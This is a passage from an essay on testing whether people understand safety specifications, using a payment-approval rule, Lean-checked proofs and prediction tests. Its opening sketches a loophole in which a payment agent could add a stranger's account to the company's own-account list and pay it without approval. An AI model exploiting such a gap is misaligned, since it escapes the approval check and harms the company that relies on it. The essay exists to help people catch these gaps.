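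A group understands a specification well enough to rely on it if each part has at least one person who understands it and someone also understands how the parts fit together. A group that doesn't understand how the parts fit together could miss the payment agent's account-list loophole. An engineer might know that the approval rule ignores transfers between the company's own accounts, and an accountant might know that the agent can edit the list of those accounts. Someone has to ask a question that involves both parts to see that the agent could add a stranger's account to the list and pay it without approval.

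Kallel and El Louadi recommend naming a person who certifies that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Naming someone makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else has checked. But the person named for a 160-page specification would mostly be certifying other people's understanding.

### Understanding through an AI's explanation

AI agents produced one of the first guides to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading the shortened version, and no human has yet refereed their guide. A mistake in it might confuse readers, but it would not make the theorem doubtful, because Lean has checked the proof. An explanation of a specification is riskier, because people use it to decide whether the specification is right, and a fluent summary, like a back-translation, can leave out a crucial detail.

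People can rely on what an AI has taught them if they can test it against something other than the AI. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who had never written Lean, had a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, and formalised it with AI coding agents. Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow from one further claim. With that claim isolated, Fukui could see that the manuscript had never proved it. The manuscript had shown only that certain expressions are not squares as polynomials, but they can still take square values. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet when *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Fukui can now say exactly what is missing, and does not have to take an AI's word that the rest is sound.

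This protection disappears if the same AI supplies both the explanation and the examples for testing it, because the examples may not cover what the explanation left out.

### A test of prediction

Prediction is the easiest of the three abilities to measure. Readers study a specification, using any explanations they like. They then see new cases and say whether the specification allows each one and whether it should. A computer can check the first answer. If that answer is wrong, the reader has misunderstood the specification. If it is right but differs from the second answer, the specification may be wrong.

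Here are four cases for the repaired payment rule, which requires each payment to have its own earlier approval for the same payee and amount:

| Run | Allowed? | A wrong prediction suggests that the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Approve £50 for Ann, pay Ann £20, pay Ann £30 | no | thinks only the totals must match |
| Approve £20 for Ann twice, pay Ann £20 once | yes | thinks every approval must lead to a payment |
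| Pay Ann £20, then approve £20 for Ann | no | overlooks the order |
| Approve £20 for Ann, wait a year, pay Ann £20 | yes | imagines an expiry date |

In the last case, many companies would say the rule should not allow the payment, and would discover that approvals need an expiry date.

The test cases for a mathematical definition are objects. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the numbers of corners, edges and faces satisfy *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. If the definition of a solid does not exclude holes and cavities, it admits a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It also admits a picture frame, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 if it has diagonal joints at the corners. But if the front and the back are each a single ring-shaped face, the result is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the formula holds by accident and a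 tester who tried only that frame would miss the problem.

In the second half of the test, readers receive several copies of the specification and have to find the ones with a planted, damaging error. Some copies should be intact or contain only harmless rewording, as in the benchmark for claimcheck. Xena's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which doesn't exclude zero, would make a good item.

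A reader who predicts 59 randomly chosen cases without a mistake has shown with 95 percent confidence that their accuracy on cases of that kind is above 95 percent. Someone whose true accuracy was 95 percent would do this only 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8 percent of the time. A reader who makes one mistake needs 93 cases to show the same. Random cases may be mostly easy, so the test also needs cases for each condition in the specification where the outcome depends on that condition alone.

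A reader could reasonably be said to understand a safety specification if they reach that accuracy, do not repeatedly fail on any one condition, find at least nine in ten planted errors, and object to no more than one in ten sound copies. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement and should be stricter when the stakes are higher. They are already demanding, since attendees at the symposium on temporal logic got about 8 percent of such predictions wrong.

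The test needs a computer that can work out the right verdict, so it cannot be used for a property like "causes no serious harm". Like random testing, it would also miss a very rare loophole. If the specification's author might be hostile, someone else has to choose the cases.

Passing these checks would not show that a reader can explain why the specification is right. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to present a single result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where a representative would have to defend its definitions and answer unrehearsed questions. A similar exercise could test whether people who approve a safety specification can explain it. A colleague would pick any condition in the specification and ask them what could go wrong without it.
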